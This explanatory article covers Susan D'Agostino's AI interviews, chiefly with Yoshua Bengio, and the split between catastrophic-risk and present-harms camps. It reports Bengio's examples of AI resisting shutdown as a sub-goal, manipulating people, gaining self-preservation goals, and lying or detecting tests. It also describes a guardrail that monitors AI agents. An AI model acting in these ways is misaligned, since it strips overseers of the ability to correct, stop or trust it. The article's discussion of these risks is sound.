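# Susan D'Agostino's interviews on AI risk for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

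## Who is Susan D'Agostino, and whom did she interview about AI for the Bulletin?

Susan D'Agostino is an American mathematician and science writer. She joined the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine and website on man-made threats, as an associate editor in February 2021, and later contributed as an outside writer. She published at least two interviews about artificial intelligence there. One, from October 2023, is with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the most prominent researchers to warn of catastrophe from advanced AI. The Bulletin's website lists the other with her byline and subject categories, but no title, date or interviewee.

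The Bengio interview appeared in the Bulletin, which atomic scientists founded because of the atomic bomb. That year, AI researchers were arguing in public over whether AI posed a comparable danger.

### A mathematician on the nuclear desk

In August 2021, D'Agostino described her career to Allison Henrich, a mathematician at Seattle University, in *An Interview with Science Writer Susan D'Agostino*. She had dropped out of calculus in high school and majored in anthropology in college. At 25, while working full time, she enrolled in a night class in precalculus and decided to pursue a doctorate in mathematics, which she later earned at Dartmouth College. She then spent nearly a decade as a mathematics professor at a regional university, where she won tenure but gave it up after the school became mostly online. She told Henrich that "my pursuit of math was intended to offer fodder for my writing."

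When the Bulletin hired D'Agostino, she had published a general-interest book, *How to Free Your Inner Mathematician* (2020), and was studying for a master's degree in science writing at Johns Hopkins University. In the notice of her appointment, *Susan D'Agostino joins the Bulletin* (2021), editor in chief John Mecklin praised her experience of "communicating with top-level experts in many scientific fields".

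AI was outside D'Agostino's main job, which a second staff notice, *Bulletin's Susan D'Agostino earns MA in science writing* (2021), describes as overseeing nuclear risk coverage. The Bulletin lists other pieces of hers under nuclear energy, nuclear weapons and climate change, and an opinion piece under the Doomsday Clock. But the job left her free to explore other subjects. She told Henrich that she had one editorial meeting a week and otherwise made her own schedule, took up a new topic in mathematics or science every few weeks, and talked one-on-one with leading scientists in the areas she covered.

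AI became central to her work after she left the Bulletin's staff. She joined Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, as its technology and innovation reporter, according to Talking Biz News' *D'Agostino joins Inside Higher Ed as tech and innovation reporter*. The date of the move is unclear, but she was writing there at some point after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Spencer Fellows, the website of a journalism fellowship she won, mentions her Inside Higher Ed articles on designing assignments "in a ChatGPT era". Her fellowship project covered the spread of AI in American university life and its risks and benefits for students and society. She has also written for Quanta, a magazine about mathematics and science, before and after her time at the Bulletin.

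### Why a magazine about the bomb covers AI

According to the University of Chicago podcast *Big Brains*, a group of Manhattan Project scientists at the university started the Bulletin in 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They had helped build the atomic bomb but had protested against its use on people, and they wanted fellow scientists to help shape national and international policy on the weapon.

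At least one of the Bulletin's founders worried about more than nuclear fission. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson's Interview*, Bronson, who became the Bulletin's executive director in 2015, spoke about co-founder Eugene Rabinowitch's concern with the "Pandora's box of modern science". That phrase would cover any discovery that scientists can't undo, which gives the Bulletin a reason to write about AI that is decades older than ChatGPT.

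The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) now lists four main coverage areas: nuclear weapons and energy, climate change, biological threats and "other disruptive technologies". AI belongs to the last of these but also affects the others. In the biology section of its *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), the Bulletin raises the concern that AI could help someone design new pathogens against which people have no effective defence. This is an example of dual use, meaning that a technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that helps a chemist find a drug may also help someone find a poison. Nuclear physics is also dual-use, so the Bulletin's readers were familiar with the idea long before language models.

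The statement accompanies the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin's best-known product, which dates from 1947 and expresses its experts' estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe as minutes or seconds to midnight. In January 2026 they set it at 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been, as Salon (2026) noted in an interview with Mecklin, who was retiring after 15 years. (He was therefore the editor in chief for the whole of D'Agostino's time on the staff, and when the Bengio interview appeared.)

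People disagree about how much weight the Bulletin should give AI. The podcaster Liron Shapira discussed the 2026 Doomsday Clock on his show with Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the Bulletin's Science and Security Board. Shapira agreed that doom seemed imminent but asked why the people who set the clock did not put rogue AI first. The Bulletin treats AI as one danger among several, and people who think it is the main danger will find that too mild.

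### The terms of the dispute

Existential risk means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions but left a civilisation able to recover would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. Arguments that AI poses an existential risk usually involve both alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. If people can still switch off a misaligned system, the harm it does is limited. The fear is that a very capable system will pursue the wrong thing when people can no longer stop it.

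Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance, disinformation and misuse of data. Researchers can study them by interviewing people and checking records, without a theory of future machines.

These two sets of concerns have produced two loose camps. Researchers and commentators in the catastrophic-risk camp put extinction or other large-scale disaster first. Their best-known text is a statement from the end of May 2023, which the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) quotes in full. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The statement was twenty-two words long because the signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The Review had already talked to Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, about AI as an "existential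 story" four months before D'Agostino's interview with Bengio.

The present-harms camp puts existing damage first, and its members often see talk of extinction as a distraction. In *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call the catastrophic-risk camp "doomsayers" and include Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in it. They call the present-harms camp "reformers" and include Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team. As examples of reformers' concerns, they cite policing and legal systems that disproportionately harm people of color, software that marks down résumés with feminine-coded wording, and low-paid contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI.

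As the labels suggest, Schneier and Sanders are not neutral. They say they agree with the reformers about what is already going wrong, and their case against the doomsayers rests on two claims. The first is that regulators have limited attention, and stories of extinction draw it away from people who need protection now. The second, for which they cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, is that existential dangers will arrive slowly enough for people to see them and change course. Dealing with present harms first carries little risk if Brooks is right, but it could leave too little time to prevent the existential dangers if he is wrong.

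A reader who signed as Medo objected in a comment under the essay on the day it was published. Schneier and Sanders had treated extinction as a worry about the far future. Medo replied that recent progress had made this view out of date, because many forecasters now expected human-level AI within ten years. Someone who believes that forecast can be alarmed without caring about distant generations, so much of the disagreement between the camps is about timing.

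The camps also leave out many people. Schneier and Sanders describe another group, the "warriors", who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China. And a person can worry about both extinction and biased software, as Schneier and Sanders recommend.

### The interviews

*'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) is the only one of D'Agostino's AI interviews for the Bulletin that has both a name and a date. On the website it carries D'Agostino's byline and the categories Artificial Intelligence, Disruptive Technologies and Interviews. It was the top item in the Bulletin's 19 October newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023), so it must have appeared by that day.

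Bengio is the founder and scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In July 2023 he had taken part in a US Senate subcommittee hearing on regulating AI. According to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*, he told D'Agostino that AI could develop faster than governments can regulate it and that a new organisation to defend humanity might help.

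D'Agostino appears in the newsletter as a "science writer", with no mention of a post at the Bulletin or anywhere else. That fits freelance work, but she may still have had her job at Inside Higher Ed.

Much less is known about the other interview. It is listed under the tag "brain" on the Bulletin's website, where D'Agostino's byline appears with the categories Artificial Intelligence, Climate Change, Disruptive Technologies, Interviews, Nuclear Risk and Nuclear Weapons. The tag suggests that the interviewee is a neuroscientist, or at least someone with views on how brains and machines compare, but it is weak evidence of their field and doesn't identify them. The nuclear and climate categories would fit the period from 2021 when she ran the nuclear risk coverage, but they would fit a later freelance piece nearly as well. They also suggest that the interview covered the Bulletin's older subjects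 as well as AI, whereas the Bengio interview has no nuclear or climate category.

D'Agostino also interviewed people about AI for Quanta, separately from her work for the Bulletin. Quanta Magazine's page *Susan D'Agostino* lists a conversation with Alexei Efros, who works on how machines see, dated 24 October 2023, five days after the Bulletin's newsletter went out. It also lists a December 2024 interview with the AI pioneer Raj Reddy, whom Quanta presents as a believer in AI's power to improve lives. Her 2020 Quanta interviews with the computing pioneers Vinton Cerf, Donald Knuth and Ronald Rivest are about the internet, programming and secure elections, not AI.

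| Interviewee | Field | Outlet | Date | D'Agostino's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer science, AI | The Bulletin | October 2023 | "Science writer", no staff post given |
| Unidentified (tag "brain") | Unknown | The Bulletin | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alexei Efros | Computer vision | Quanta | 24 October 2023 | Contributing writer |
| Raj Reddy | AI | Quanta | 4 December 2024 | Contributing writer |

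D'Agostino's interviews are also easy to confuse with those of other Bulletin interviewers. Sara Goudarzi has an interview under Disruptive Technologies, the same heading as both of D'Agostino's. Elisabeth Eaves, a contributing editor, was asking about AI years before D'Agostino arrived. Eaves (2017) interviewed Jason Matheny, then the head of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, who named AI as one of the three areas of defence technology that worried him most. The interview was one of the question-and-answer pieces on existential threats that Eaves wrote for the Bulletin between 2014 and 2019, so the magazine's readers already knew the format when D'Agostino used it.

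D'Agostino did at least two interviews about AI for the Bulletin. This count comes from the website's subject listings and the October 2023 newsletter, which together fall well short of a full index of her work, so it could easily omit an interview from her staff years or from after 2023. Neither source names anyone from the present-harms camp as an interviewee of hers, but that is weak evidence that she never interviewed one, because the sources are incomplete and one of the two interviewees is unidentified.

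## What did her interviewees say about the dangers of AI?

Yoshua Bengio is the only person D'Agostino interviewed about AI for the Bulletin whose views on its dangers are on record. Her other interviewee is unidentified, and the listing for that interview doesn't show whether that person thought AI was dangerous.

The Decoder, an AI news site, and the aggregator Best of AI each published a short summary of D'Agostino's interview with Bengio. The Best of AI summary is unsigned and paraphrases him throughout. Both concentrate on his conclusions, but he explained much of his reasoning on his blog and in other interviews.

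### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio developed these fears late. According to Time, his first reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", and he needed all winter and much of the spring of 2023 to adjust to how quickly AI could surpass people. That August he compared the experience to thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asked himself whether his work towards human-level AI fitted his values. His doubts came from the "current structure of society" and from the fact that AI is dual-use. So he was worried about what people in today's world would do with machine intelligence and whether they could manage it, but he was not claiming that it is bad in itself.

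Bengio had also revised his estimate of the timing. According to the Best of AI summary, he thinks AI could match human cognitive abilities within a few years or decades. This range is wide, but his argument depends only on the short end being plausible. If human-level AI is a few years away, governments may not have time to protect democracy and national security from it.

### How it could go wrong

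The simplest danger is deliberate misuse. Best of AI lists cyberattacks, the design of lethal substances and the possibility of AI controlling the launch of nuclear weapons among Bengio's examples. Such an attack requires only a capable system and a person who wants to do harm; the system needs no aims of its own. Bengio told David Remnick, in an interview for WNYC Studios, that responsible scientists in the leading labs can't rule this out, because somebody elsewhere could make a different choice. With a system like ChatGPT, that person would need only the right instructions and wouldn't have to retrain the model.

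Bengio used a real program, Auto-GPT, to explain loss of control to Remnick. Then only weeks or months old, Auto-GPT took a chatbot with little or no agency and made it pursue a goal that a person typed in. To reach that goal, the system made up its own sub-goals. The person doesn't choose these, and some could be dangerous. For example, a very capable system can't finish a long task if someone switches it off, so preventing that becomes a useful step towards almost any goal, even for a system with no malice or survival instinct.

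Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that an AI system could be dangerous even if it had to rely on people for everything physical, as long as it could manipulate or pay them. It also wouldn't have to be better than humans at everything.

The third danger is concentration of power, which could arise even if AI does exactly what its owners want. In an interview reported by The Decoder, Bengio warned D'Agostino that if a few companies controlled the most powerful AI, they could dominate the economy and perhaps gain political control. According to the Best of AI summary, he added that AI systems could threaten democracy even if researchers found a way to make them safe. Technical research may therefore not be enough, because solving alignment would also give the owners of AI a more reliable tool.

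### The replies

Bengio opens his FAQ with one of the best objections, which is that current AI is far from human intelligence, lacks fundamental pieces and has no intentions, and that closing the gap could take decades or centuries, if people ever manage it. He agrees that pieces are missing. The objection counts against a near-term loss of control, but much less against misuse or concentration of power, because a system can help design a poison or enrich its owner without matching people in every ability.

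Since 2023, it has become difficult to argue that the dangers of AI are centuries away, whether or not AI models have intentions in the human sense. When Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, interviewed Bengio in April 2026, they discussed leading companies' efforts to get AI models to design their own successors. They also discussed models that lie and that can tell when they are being tested.

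The other main reply, from people focused on AI's present harms, is that the warnings are a distraction. The Bulletin had published a version of this argument before D'Agostino's interview. Mecklin told the Columbia Journalism Review that an article by Sara Goudarzi had noted the significant problems AI was causing, and that some observers wondered whether the warnings were meant to distract from them. Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they got governments to take AI's downsides seriously and start managing the technology.

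Bengio told Obsolete that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is a false one, and he had worked for years on the immediate harms. His third danger supports this view, since limits on the power of AI companies could help people both now and later. It's less clear that the view holds for his other two dangers. A rule against biased hiring software does nothing to stop a rogue system, and a legislature may not have time for both.

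### Buying time, and a "humanity defense organization"

Bengio told D'Agostino that regulation could reduce the damage from catastrophes and make them less likely "or, equivalently, push back the time when something really bad is going to happen", as quoted in The Decoder.

The word "equivalently" makes sense if a catastrophe has some chance of happening every year. If that chance were 2%, for illustration, the average wait would be 50 years, and rules that cut the chance to 1% would double the wait to 100. On this view, imperfect regulation can still be worth having. But a delay is valuable mainly if people use it to prepare, because if the risk continues year after year, a catastrophe will probably happen eventually.

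Best of AI reports that, besides national rules, Bengio wanted international treaties like those on nuclear weapons and a "humanity defense organization", the proposal that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put in its headline. Both accounts of the interview describe a body that would protect humanity from events that could destroy it, but they don't specify who would run it or what powers it would have.

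In the FAQ, Bengio lists "possibly using safe AI systems to help protect us" among the ways to reduce catastrophic risks, which suggests what such a body might do. This would fit his view of regulation. If laws and treaties can only make a dangerous system less likely, somebody may still build one eventually, and people will then need a defence against it.

An organisation with AI strong enough to stop a rogue system would itself be extremely powerful, so Bengio's own warning about safe AI and democracy would apply to it. He would have to explain who would control such an organisation, and a good answer matters at least as much as the technology.

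According to Obsolete, Bengio took charge of a much milder international project in November 2023, the first "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. The report was an early attempt at something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Such a panel can tell governments what the risks are but can't defend anyone from them.

### What Bengio argues now

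Bengio went on to launch LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab, in June 2025 with $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. His warnings have also become more specific. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio fears machines could have "preservation goals" of their own within ten years.

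LawZero is working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, and he explained to Wiblin how it differs from a chatbot. Developers first train today's models to imitate human writing, which he thinks passes on human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward answers that people like, which teaches a model to win approval and not necessarily to do what people want. Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would separate what people have said from established facts, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements. If it read a thousand posts claiming that the Earth is flat, it should conclude that some people have a false belief.

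Like a weather model, such a system would have no stake in the events it predicts. LawZero would first use it as a guardrail on other AI systems. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and allow the action only if the risk was low enough. This is probably the closest thing in Bengio's current work to the safe AI defenders of 2023, though the guardrail would monitor one system at a time rather than protect humanity as a whole.

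Bengio also wants to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would safely achieve a user's goal. The agent would then pursue goals, which is what worried him about Auto-GPT. He believes the predictor's mathematical guarantees can carry over to the agent, but critics doubt the approach would be as reliable in practice. They also say it may arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, and building a model to rival the best would cost billions.

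Wiblin was also doubtful, and asked why the big companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if, as Bengio suggests, it might be more capable than its rivals. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing to try a different approach. He also said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try. That is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't make the research more likely to succeed, or to succeed in time.

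The biggest change in Bengio's view since 2023 is that he now thinks people using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid the latter. Scientist AI would not prevent such a dictatorship, and its guarantees wouldn't apply if someone removed the guardrail on purpose. He proposes that a coalition of countries, starting with democracies, develop advanced AI safely, share the benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others. He prefers a coalition to a single company or government because it can better survive one bad member. This partly answers the question of who controls the defenders, but rival powers would need to be able to check that the others are keeping their promises, and he says the methods for doing that still need research.

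### Raj Reddy's optimism

Raj Reddy is much more cheerful. D'Agostino's interview with him, *The AI Pioneer With Provocative Plans for Humanity*, appeared in Quanta Magazine, not the Bulletin. Its introduction contrasts him with people who "fret about technology's social impacts".

This doesn't directly contradict Bengio. Worries about "social impacts" sound closer to present harms than to extinction, and someone can believe that AI can improve lives and also think it could end them. Bengio's point about dual use assumes that the benefits are real. To answer him, an optimist would have to show that the dangers are very unlikely or that people will be able to handle them.

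The known views range from Bengio's alarm to Reddy's confidence, and both men helped create the technology they were discussing. The view of the Bulletin's unidentified interviewee is unknown.

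## How did she present the dispute between catastrophic risk and present harms?

D'Agostino's interview with Bengio seems to have been mainly about a dispute among people who build AI. In a one-sentence introduction, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists the interview's topics as attention-grabbing headlines about AI, taboos among AI researchers, and why top researchers may disagree about the risks to humanity, and does not mention present harms.

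That sentence is weak evidence of how D'Agostino handled the conversation, and an editor may have written it. Neither it nor The Decoder's short summary gives the wording of her questions, her follow-ups or the critics she named, so they don't show whether she put the present-harms objection to Bengio, or how strongly. Bengio discussed all three subjects elsewhere in 2023, and those accounts show how far discussing them leads to that objection.

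### Headlines, taboos and disagreement

Bengio objected to the claim in a BBC headline of 31 May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He writes on his blog that he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who, like him, had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for society. He doubted the direction of his research, but the headline made it sound as if he despaired of all of it.

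The Bulletin's own headline, "'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio: We need a humanity defense organization", also grabs attention. It uses the same "godfather" label as the BBC and features Bengio's most dramatic proposal. Editors usually write headlines, so D'Agostino may not have chosen it.

Bengio's remarks about taboos seem to describe silence more than prohibition. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he told the journalist Garrison Lovely that extinction had not been a subject in machine learning. About ten years earlier, he had supervised a master's student, David Krueger, who was very concerned about it, but Bengio had given the issue little attention. He guessed that the share of researchers who took an interest had risen from 0.1% to perhaps 5%, though he laughed as he said it, so the numbers are only an impression. Yet Lovely cites a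 large 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI at 5% or more. If both figures are roughly right, many researchers saw a real danger and ignored it, as one would expect if the subject were taboo.

Bengio attributes the disagreement mainly to psychology. Researchers want to believe that their work does good, so they look for reassuring arguments when someone suggests that it could be hugely destructive. He includes himself, since Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* had persuaded him intellectually that misaligned AI could be dangerous, but he carried on with his research much as before. He also thinks people who are certain of doom are as closed-minded as people who ridicule the idea as science fiction.

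His other explanation is better because it doesn't assume that anyone is deceiving themselves. It draws on a 1939 discussion between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Two people can agree on a probability and still disagree about what to do, since a scientist should avoid unsupported claims but a decision-maker may have to act before the evidence is available.

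Neither explanation fits the present-harms camp very well. Someone who has spent years criticising AI companies isn't protecting a self-image as a builder of beneficial AI. The camp's main complaint is about who is causing harm now and who profits from it, which doesn't depend on the probability of extinction. An interviewer could ask at length why leading AI researchers disagree without ever reaching that complaint.

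### The objection at full strength

DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, makes the complaint forcefully. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* quotes DAIR's view that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". DAIR wants regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

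If companies choose to deploy harmful systems, talk of rogue AI shifts the blame from the company to the machine. This objection would hold even if legislators had time to address every risk, so it goes further than the charge that talk of extinction distracts them.

Bengio answered part of this dispute when he told Lovely that the regulations he wants cover all the risks, including human rights violations, disinformation, and crises in finance, jobs and democracy. Under his proposal, governments would register the big models and could withdraw registration from an unsafe one. Countries that agreed on minimum standards would trade freely with one another and put up barriers against those that didn't.

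A register would make companies accountable for their models, which is close to what DAIR asks for. But software that marks down women's résumés may be too small to need registering, and a register would do little for the badly paid contractors who prepare training data.

Lovely also told Bengio that some critics call existential risk speculative. Bengio called this criticism dishonest, because nobody can have statistics on an event that hasn't happened, and people still have to make decisions about it. That is a fair reply to a demand for statistics, but a critic could accept it and still think documented harms deserve attention before conjectured ones.

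### The other side in the Bulletin

The present-harms case appeared elsewhere in the Bulletin. On the day the May 2023 extinction statement came out, Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. She asked why people who feared the technology so much kept releasing and improving it. Unlike a tsunami, she pointed out, AI is something people can slow or stop.

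Goudarzi also quoted a tweet by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem. She wrote that the right response was to "make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask."

The article is itself incomplete, since no signatory responds to Bender. Goudarzi's remark that language models "aren't very good at innovating" has also aged badly, but Bender's complaint doesn't depend on it, because a company can build a highly capable model from stolen data.

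Mike Laws of the Columbia Journalism Review thought the article sounded somewhat sceptical, and a week later he asked the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, about it. Mecklin replied that Goudarzi had "simply said the statement had been issued" and mentioned differing views. His description left out that her article also made an argument of its own.

Laws reasonably questioned that argument. Goudarzi had criticised technologists for sounding the alarm about their own creation, but Manhattan Project veterans had founded the Bulletin to do much the same. Mecklin saw no inconsistency and said that the magazine's staff and contributors had always offered varied and sometimes conflicting views. He might have added that the founders weren't selling the weapons they warned about.

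As an example of that variety, Mecklin pointed to "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", a Newsweek article co-written by Rachel Bronson, the Bulletin's chief executive. Bronson sounded more cautious in February 2024. In a clip that Shapira included in his conversation with Daniel Holz, she said that the Bulletin had found AI leaders' warnings familiar and worth hearing, but "we're not yet convinced that it's existential". She wasn't yet convinced that AI was no longer a tool under people's control.

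The Bulletin was publishing several sides of the dispute when D'Agostino's interview appeared. Its newsletter from the month before (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) promoted a magazine issue on the "hype, peril, and promise" of AI, with an introduction that ChatGPT wrote for Mecklin. It also included an article arguing that people who worry about humanity should be more scared of humans than of AI. In a later piece, included in the Bulletin's *artificial intelligence* listing, Walter Scheirer urges President Trump to focus on "real—not speculative—concerns".

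The magazine has since emphasized the power of AI companies more. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI Power Trip* (2025) announced a year-long series on how AI developers are gaining control of governance, information, energy and the military-industrial complex. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, supports the series. Future of Life Institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) page lists a grant of $315,975.

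So a funder from the catastrophic-risk camp paid for journalism on a subject that matters greatly to the present-harms camp. The two camps may have common ground here, since Bengio also fears concentrated power. A sceptic could reply that the institute wants to slow these companies down and benefits from critical coverage of them. The grant page specifies the subject of the articles but not their conclusions.

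Goudarzi's tone had softened by the end of that year. In *Introduction*, Goudarzi (2025) presented both the forecast of human-level AI and the view that hype distracts from immediate harms, without choosing between them. She quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as saying there is "nowhere near a consensus view" on AI's next decade.

### What an interview can and can't do

A question-and-answer interview presents one person's view, though a magazine can balance it with other articles. The format suits Bengio because his position makes more sense after he has explained how he changed his mind. The Decoder's summary of his conversation with D'Agostino quotes him only once.

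The drawback of an interview is that opponents can take part only if the interviewer speaks for them, and it helps if the interviewer names them. When Lovely cited unnamed critics, Bengio could call their argument dishonest without anyone there to object. Lovely then brought up Larry Page, the Google co-founder, who has reportedly called arguments against superintelligent AI "speciesist". This time Bengio made a specific proposal, to criminalise work towards AI systems that could overpower people and are designed to have their own self-interest.

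Shapira pressed even harder when he interviewed Holz about the Doomsday Clock. Holz had just estimated about a 10% to 20% chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI by 2050, with large uncertainties. Shapira asked how that estimate fit with Bronson's remark, and complained that the public could learn nothing about probabilities from "not yet convinced". He also said the Bulletin had never explicitly acknowledged the risk of misalignment. Holz conceded that the clock statement might not list it and promised to reread the statement, but said misalignment was one of the reasons for the board's concern about AI.

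Bronson wasn't there, so Holz guessed at her defence. He said he knew her and that she would agree there was a worrying chance of the worst outcomes. He may well be right, but she might have put it differently.

Another solution is to invite both sides. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, to look for common ground. They could correct each other's accounts of their views, but they had to share the time. Inviting two opponents also makes it easy to forget there are more than two positions.

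The choice of guest matters a lot when an interview has only one. D'Agostino's identified interviewees on AI, for the Bulletin and Quanta together, are Bengio, Alexei Efros and Raj Reddy. All three are male computer scientists who helped build the technology, yet she told Henrich in 2021 that she relished opportunities to have more women and underrepresented scientists as sources.

D'Agostino had plenty of potential guests in the present-harms camp. The four "reformers" Schneier and Sanders name are all women, and one, Cathy O'Neil, trained as a mathematician, as D'Agostino did. Her three guests come from an incomplete list, so they don't prove a preference. But with these guests, D'Agostino had to raise the case against the builders herself.

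### Are there really two camps?

The division into camps may be misleading. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier says he signed the May 2023 extinction statement although he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had read it as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which people should take seriously without panicking. The headlines about extinction surprised him. They reflected the statement fairly, since it mentions extinction in its first few words, but they made its signatories look more united than they were. Less than five months later, Schneier criticised the "doomsayers" in print.

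Bengio, too, is hard to assign to one side of the dispute. Before 2023 he helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, led an international working group on responsible AI and worked on biases that could lead to discrimination. Lovely presents him as a counterexample to the idea that people who fear extinction neglect present harms.

The harms of AI form a range, which supports Bengio's view that the choice between ethics and safety is a false one. He prefers the term "loss of control" to "existential risk" because people could lose control of an AI system and suffer for it without dying out. Disinformation, cyberattacks and financial crises also fall between a biased decision and extinction, and it isn't obvious where one camp's concerns should stop and the other's begin. His view also has practical support, since registration, monitoring and research into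 how to test models could help with many of these harms at once.

In October 2023, the same month as Bengio's interview, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth AI campaign group, published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address both current and future harms. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement, believes it would be reckless either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them, Popular Science reported.

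These examples show that a person or a law can take both kinds of harm seriously, but not that both will get a fair share of the effort. Lovely acknowledges that many people working on existential risk don't really focus on immediate harms, and Bengio's own research has turned towards preventing catastrophe since 2023.
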